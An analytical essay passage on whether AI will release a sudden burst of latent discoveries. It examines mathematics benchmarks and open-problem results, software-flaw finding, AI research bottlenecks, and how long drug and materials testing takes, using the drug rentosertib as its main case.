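The test changed between the scores of 38% and 88%, so the rise may have been less sudden than it looks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 problems that needed correcting and 7 that it removed. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. If all 19 faulty problems were among those 48 and were impossible to score on, it had solved 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the revised test, which would make the sequence 62%, 75%, 88% and 98%.

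Percentages can't move much near 0 or 100, so odds give a fairer picture of the trend. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means about 40 to 1. Over the 14 months, the odds doubled about every six weeks on average. They doubled roughly every two months until January and every five weeks after that, though the corrections explain some of the difference. This growth is extremely fast, but it is hard to find a sudden jump in it.

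Successive models also overlapped in the problems they solved. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, AI systems had between them solved 13 of the 48 problems before GPT-5.2 Pro, although no single system had solved more than 9. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four new ones. The record for a single system therefore rose from 9 to 15, while the number of problems solved by at least one system rose only from 13 to 17.

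OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the private problems with their solutions, but the scores don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

Access to published work seems to help AI systems solve mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compared several systems on the test's easier problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only one that could search the web, solved 14 problems that none of the others had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because some problems require adapting a result from the literature.

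### Open problems

Somebody already knew the answers to all the problems in that test, so solving them produced no latent findings. Open problems are more relevant because a proof can establish a latent finding without new observations.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a controlled test on open problems. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked 68 conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 per attempt. They had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the four older models settled none.

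In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none.

One of the conjectures it settled goes back to 1931, when Paul Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that such savings are limited, so that the largest of $n$ numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this. For any positive $\epsilon$, however small, there is a set of this kind whose largest number $N$ satisfies

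$$N \le \epsilon\,2^n$$

The best earlier construction had reached about $0.22 \times 2^n$. The new argument builds the sets from matrices using linear algebra. Mathematicians already had the data and equipment they needed, so this is a clear case of a finding that went undiscovered because nobody had thought of the right argument.

Results on another conjecture suggest a capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in all six of its attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, while each of the older models failed with a budget of $300. But the older models had only one attempt each, so some of those failures could have been bad luck.

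### The Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the work took about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model.

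The agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and check it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions of dollars", which is plausible. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

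The approach already existed. Scientific American traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who realised they might make the equations break down by using the term for an outside force, which most experts left out. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took this up about a year before the announcement, with help from Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction, blow up. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress, but OpenAI denies having seen their work.

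Whoever deserves the credit, the result became a realistic target only recently, once the forcing method existed. At least one other team was close, so OpenAI may have brought the result forward by only months.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's papers fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

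Most of the results were cheap to produce. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, notes that one prompt to one agent was usually enough. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI produced one exception by a different procedure. It concerns the zeta function, and the places where this function equals zero determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing strip of the region where zeros might lie.

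The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This resembles Swanson's discoveries, except that a computer could confirm the connection without a clinical trial. Most AI solutions to open problems may be of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom say many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for a few famous ones, and add that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged old one.

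Some of the October papers also build on others. One settles whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers cite the result on the zeta function. This is the chain reaction that could make findings cluster in the release model. It can happen quickly in mathematics because a later proof can use an earlier one as soon as a computer has checked it.

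### Whether mathematics had a jump

OpenAI announced one major AI result in May 2026. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and the 372 results came in October. The October release was unprecedented in mathematics, and by a simple count of results it was surely a jump.

But the number of results depends on effort as well as ability. The ten results in August were a selection, whereas in October OpenAI tried 4,000 problems and published what worked. If it had tried 400 similar problems, it might have had about 37 results.

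Broader measures of ability rose much less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on an index that combines many tests, compared with 164 and 162 for the next two models. OpenAI's internal model was considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra, so the index may understate how far the best systems had advanced. Even so, the most likely explanation is that ability rose steeply but continuously and reached a level where many open problems became solvable at about the same time.

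This is probably the closest thing so far to the burst that the sudden-release view predicts. But it came before superintelligence, as the gradual-use view predicts, and the model produced no result for about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems.

### Software flaws

A flaw in a program follows from its code, so an analyst who has the code has all the evidence, and can often confirm the flaw by running the program. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software, and described it as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the two skills separately.

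To measure how well models exploit software flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a discontinuity of about 0.6 years, compared with just over five years for the one in computer chess. Because the trend is so steep, seven months of progress is still a large gain in capability.

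In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute also calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models, but he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break.

The evidence on finding software flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some bugs that Mythos Preview found had survived years of heavy testing. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models of this class did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

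Spending rose at the same time as ability, so greater ability may not fully explain this apparent burst of latent findings. Anthropic had offered the organisations up to $100 million worth of free use, so they searched much harder than before. Nobody knows how many of the flaws an older model would have found with the same budget. One startup says even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

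The code library curl is the most informative case, because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview arrived. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The gradual-use view predicts this result for code that weaker systems have already searched.

Elsewhere, flaws had accumulated partly because nobody had paid for such a thorough search. Grace's argument that people use up easy gains early is weaker where nobody has looked for them. In such cases, a large budget could produce findings as suddenly as a better model would. The better model may still save labour in checking the findings. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

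### Old ideas in AI papers

Unlike most new theorems and software repairs, latent findings about AI research could improve AI itself.

One proponent of rapid AI progress calls the untested ideas in published computer science and neuroscience papers an *innovation overhang*. Researchers often propose a method, try it on the small computers of their time and move on. Automated researchers could test these forgotten methods on modern hardware, or combine the assumptions of two papers and test the result. Although most attempts would fail, automated researchers could make a very large number of them.

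Such ideas are promising, but the papers give only weak evidence for them, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which ones work. These experiments run on computers, but computing power costs money. Sceptics reply that AI companies already have more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

The cost of finding forgotten ideas that work depends heavily on how large a test each idea needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 out of 10,000 forgotten ideas work. If a small test costing $1,000 can show whether an idea works, testing them all costs $10 million, or $200,000 per success. If an idea shows its value only in a large model, at $1 million a test, the total is $10 billion, or $200 million per success.

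People who believe in the overhang expect small tests to be enough for many unfamiliar ideas, and say that companies could move computing power from training to experiments. One guess is that experiments get only 4% of the total, so raising their share to 67% would give them about 17 times as much. But Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites research suggesting that companies already use most of their research and development computing for producing data and internal research, and much less for final training runs. If so, the switch may help much less.

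### How much computing power limits AI research

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, try to estimate whether improvements in AI software could lead to further improvements at an accelerating rate. They use a quantity $r$, defined so that doubling research input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by $2^r$. Each round of improvement speeds up the next if $r$ is above 1, but progress gradually slows if $r$ is below 1.

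One of their estimates uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85 (these are continuous growth rates, so 1.1 means roughly tripling). Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight in research input,

$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3 + 0.33\times0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This figure is too close to 1 to settle the question, and it holds only if computing power grows along with the number of researchers. If automation multiplies the researchers but the supply of chips stays the same, only the researchers' third of the input grows, and the relevant figure falls to about 0.32. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1 if the supply of chips is fixed.

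They don't trust these numbers much, because their data leave out ideas that companies borrow from academics and because they assume that software progress has been steady. They suggest getting better evidence by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. A stock of good ideas from the past would speed up progress for a time whatever $r$ is, but if $r$ is below 1, the extra speed would fade as the stock ran down.

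### Whether AI research is enough to master other fields

Fast progress in AI research would matter more for the existing record if it produced systems that were good at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it won't:

1. AI systems become good at what they practise. Developers often have to build a new training exercise for each weakness they find, which can take an engineer a week.
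2. For most work, AI companies have plenty of writing about the task but no record of people doing it. A model can write convincing strategy advice for a board game and still play it badly.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. A system that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether it is improving at the real thing, and companies learn what customers want only by seeing what they do.
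5. AI will therefore master most kinds of work only by doing them in the real economy.

Reed makes an exception for programming because a program is the work itself rather than a description of it. The same is true of a mathematical proof. So rapid progress in the fields described here is compatible with Reed's argument, and is only weak evidence that medicine or management will also progress rapidly.

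Forethought agrees that today's systems need far too many examples, but expects automated researchers to solve that problem first. Software progress largely consists of getting the same ability from less data and computing power, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. Progress would slow when AI became too good to learn from human experts. It would also slow when AI invented techniques that no textbook explains, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax".

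Forethought doesn't think these obstacles would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months without them. If the obstacles make each advance take 50% longer, the three take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

On this view, the result would be a way of learning at least as efficient as a person's. Forethought expects it to work in other fields because learning methods transfer much better than trained systems. The method behind AlphaZero, for example, can learn both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in an ordinary job then recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

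That last step supports part of Reed's case, because the recordings would be new data. The remaining dispute is over how much new data AI would need and how long people would take to collect it. Reed told Transformer that even AI research depends on skills that nobody has recorded, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Forethought accepts that there is much less data showing good research judgment than there is code, and that such gaps might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed is also right that a system can improve on a test without improving at the work. On one well-known test, the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept.

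The paradigm tax may also affect the innovation overhang. Current models have learned popular techniques well from millions of explanations and examples. They may handle a method that appeared only in one obscure 1995 paper as poorly as one invented yesterday. If later systems can learn a technique properly from a single paper, many forgotten ideas could become usable at about the same time. Researchers would still have to test them with a limited supply of chips, which would spread the gains over time.

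## How long it takes to test and use a finding

Unlike a computer-checked proof, a finding about a disease or a material usually has to pass a series of physical tests before anyone can use it. If AI produces many such findings at once, the technologies based on them may therefore not arrive as suddenly.

### Rentosertib, from old data to patients

The drug rentosertib (formerly ISM001-055) shows how long the tests can take. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable disease that gradually scars the lungs. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) dates the finding to the end of 2019, when Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a promising target.

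Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) explain in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the software ranked genes using stored measurements of patients' tissue, papers, grant applications and trial records. Its users restricted the list to a class of proteins called kinases, and to targets that were relatively new and that a pill could plausibly reach. Biologists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. The team then used another stored dataset, on individual lung cells, to simulate switching the gene off. This evidence made TNIK a promising target, so it was a latent finding in the weak sense.

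Chemists still needed a molecule that blocks TNIK. The first molecules they made from the software's designs bound well to the protein but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. After improving the design, the team tested the best molecule in mice and rats, and later gave it to 78 healthy volunteers in a phase I trial, which mainly checks safety.

The first published trial in patients, called phase IIa, ran from June 2023 to August 2024 with 71 people. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that after 12 weeks, the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the 17 on a placebo had lost 20. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to 248. Chance could still explain the difference, which is a good reason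 to run a larger trial.

Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient in phase III had received a dose. The company plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. It expects results in December 2029 and, if all goes well, approval in September 2030. The four years from that first dose to approval would be close to normal. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found a median of 4.2 years, though for only nine companies.

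The table compares rentosertib with typical times. The figures for phases II and III and for approval come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, and Insilico Medicine (2026) gives the usual time to choose a candidate. The figure for animal tests and phase I is the median time between the first animal study and the first trial in patients for multiple sclerosis drugs, from *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?*

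| Stage | Typical years | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and a candidate molecule | 2.5–4 | about 1.5 |
| Animal safety tests and phase I | about 4 | about 2 |
| Phase II, until phase III starts | 3.6 | 3.25 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 3.25 (planned) |
| Application and approval | 1.3 | 0.75 (planned) |
| Total | about 15 | 10.75 |

Manufacturing can add more time. Companies normally work out large-scale production during the trials, so a simple pill may be ready soon after approval. But the antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months from the start of clinical development to European approval. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* suggests this was partly because its manufacturing process needed repeated changes.

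### How much of the delay AI could remove

If AI had found TNIK and designed the molecule instantly, rentosertib would have taken 9.25 years instead of 10.75. The speed-up would have been

$$\frac{10.75}{10.75-1.5} \approx 1.16$$

Greater intelligence in the discovery stage can't improve on that figure. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the early work but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

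The potential gain is larger for an entirely new type of drug. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years between the beginnings of a new technology and the first approved drug based on it, and clinical trials typically started after 29 years. If AI could remove those 29 years, a new type of drug would arrive about five times as fast. AI couldn't have saved that much time on rentosertib because chemists already knew how to make pills that block kinases.

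Little of rentosertib's delay comes from the time needed to treat patients. The treatment periods in its phase IIa and phase III trials add up to about 15 months, while 25 months passed between the end of phase IIa and the first dose in phase III, and Insilico expects to need another 26 months to recruit patients. The 25-month gap could have been longer, but the company skipped a phase IIb trial in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Recruitment might go faster than planned. The phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients in nine months at 22 sites, and at the same rate per site, the 50 or so sites in phase III would need about 18 months.

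AI could also help by choosing drugs that are more likely to work. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach approval. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials, reports higher success rates for AI-driven programmes. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) calls the benefit "tantalizing". But companies that use AI may differ from others in other ways, so AI may not be the cause. If AI did double the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, but they would not arrive any sooner.

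So far, trials as a whole have not become faster. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives the typical time in clinical development as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. This is weak evidence about current AI, because most drugs that finished in 2025 had entered trials about a decade earlier.

### Old drugs and new materials

A drug that is already on the market can skip the chemistry, most of the animal tests and usually phase I. Based on the typical times in the table, that removes about seven years and leaves about eight. The process can be much quicker. British researchers began testing the old steroid dexamethasone against Covid-19 in March 2020 and announced in June that it saved lives, and hospitals started using it the same day. Baricitinib received full American approval for Covid-19 in May 2022, a little over two years after BenevolentAI proposed it.

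Covid-19 was unusually easy to study, since hospitals had thousands of patients and doctors knew within a month who had survived. Robin's candidate for macular degeneration, ripasudil, is also an existing drug, but the disease progresses over years, so a trial would need much longer to show a benefit. Money can also be an obstacle, because no company stands to earn much from proving a new use for a drug whose patent has expired.

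New materials don't need clinical trials unless they go inside the body, but somebody has to make them, measure them and find a way to produce them cheaply. In 1980 John Goodenough's group reported that lithium cobalt oxide would make a good battery electrode, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries 11 years later.

AI has made predicting materials far easier than making them. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME program proposed 2.2 million crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about one in 500. This shows that the predictions can be right, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of those listed, for example, contained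 scarce radioactive elements.

Also in 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than predicted. A later Microsoft program, MatterGen, designs materials to have a chosen property. Its developers had one design made with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and the measured stiffness was 169. This is encouraging, but it's a single material, and nobody has shown that it is useful.

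### A queue of 5,000 findings

Even quick tests can cause a long delay if there are too many candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that AI produces 5,000 candidate findings at once and laboratories can test 500 a year. The last candidate waits ten years. If the laboratories test the candidates in random order, they get about a tenth of the total value each year.

Now suppose that the best 500 candidates hold 80% of the value and that AI can rank them first. The laboratories then get 80% of the value in the first year and only about 2% in each later year. Weighted by value, the average wait falls from 5 years to

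$$0.8\times0.5 + 0.2\times5.5 = 1.5 \text{ years}$$

A less accurate ranking would still help a lot. If only half of the best 500 were tested in the first year, that year's tests would deliver about 41% of the value. But a ranking is a prediction from existing data, so it will be poor wherever the data contain little evidence about which candidates work.

Long tests delay a burst of results, while limited testing capacity spreads it out. If every test took eight years but laboratories could run all 5,000 at once, the results would arrive together in year eight. If each test took a week but laboratories could run only 500 a year, the first results would come almost immediately and the rest would be spread over a decade. Drug development has both long tests and limited capacity.

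Long trials therefore don't rule out a sudden release of findings, but it would require either a great deal of testing capacity or a very good ranking of which findings to test. Any jump in medicine might come most of a decade after the jump in AI.

On the gradual-use view, weaker systems will already have filled the queue of findings waiting to be tested by the time a superintelligence arrives, and most new medicines will come from those findings for years afterward. A drug for a target that AI identified in December 2026 would reach patients in about September 2037 if it followed rentosertib's schedule. At first, the superintelligence might contribute most by changing the order in which findings are tested.

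If the new-observations view is right, testing old candidates has another drawback, because it takes up laboratories that could be making the missing measurements. But a single trial can sometimes do both. Insilico plans to measure proteins in its phase III patients, partly to find out which other diseases rentosertib might treat.

### Whether testing can become much faster

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Adesiji and colleagues (2025) surveyed published comparisons and found that such laboratories typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simple strategy such as choosing at random. In the same year, chemists at North Carolina State University reported a system that collects at least ten times as much data by measuring a reaction continuously while its ingredients change, instead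 of waiting for each mixture to settle.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to test more than 36,000 mixtures for producing proteins outside living cells, and had cut the cost by 40%. The work took only six rounds of experiments because the laboratory could run thousands of tests at once.

These gains matter most where laboratory work is the main obstacle, as it often is for materials, and less for drugs. If robots had cut rentosertib's first 18 months to three, patients would get the drug 15 months earlier.

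Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably still deliver a century of technological progress in a decade, measured by the pace of the past hundred years. By its estimate, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In its conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which comes to

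$$5^{10} \approx 10{,}000{,}000$$

Forethought accepts that slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold back progress. To allow for this, it rounds the required growth up to 1,000-fold and multiplies it by ten. That still leaves a thousand times more growth than required.

The conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten, which is an assumption. Forethought responds to the objection that extra thinking can't shorten a year-long trial by arguing that progress is an average across fields, so rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could compensate for a lack of progress in medicine. That may be right, but a century of progress on average could then include very little in medicine.

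Forethought also expects researchers to get more from each experiment. With AI able to do so much thinking, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best possible experiments and analysing the results. People, and later robots, could run many more experiments in parallel. AI could also answer some questions from existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Simulations are reliable only where scientists already understand the system well, so they are more promising for crystals than for a whole patient.

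In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society benefits. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that use lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

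Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will cure most diseases and people who treat clinical trials as the end of the discussion. They ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by doing more of it on computers or reforming regulators. The American drug regulator took a step in this direction in April 2025, when it announced a plan to phase out animal testing for some medicines in favour of methods that include computer models.

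Existing fast-track programmes seem to shorten drug development modestly. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that rare-disease drugs in two American programmes took a median of 7.2 years in clinical development, compared with 8.2 years for other rare-disease drugs. Regulators choose promising drugs for these programmes, so the one-year difference may overstate the programmes' effect. One drug, adagrasib, took 2.9 years.

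Rentosertib's history partly supports both sides. The long waits between and during its trials were mostly organisational, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, but people could therefore shorten such waits without any change in biology, as Forethought hopes. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines went through clinical development in eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infectious diseases. That is 11 times as fast, or roughly the pace of a century's progress in a decade. Governments achieved this by paying for factories before the trial results were in and by letting trial phases overlap. They did so for only a handful of products against one disease, and nobody has tried it with hundreds of drugs at once.
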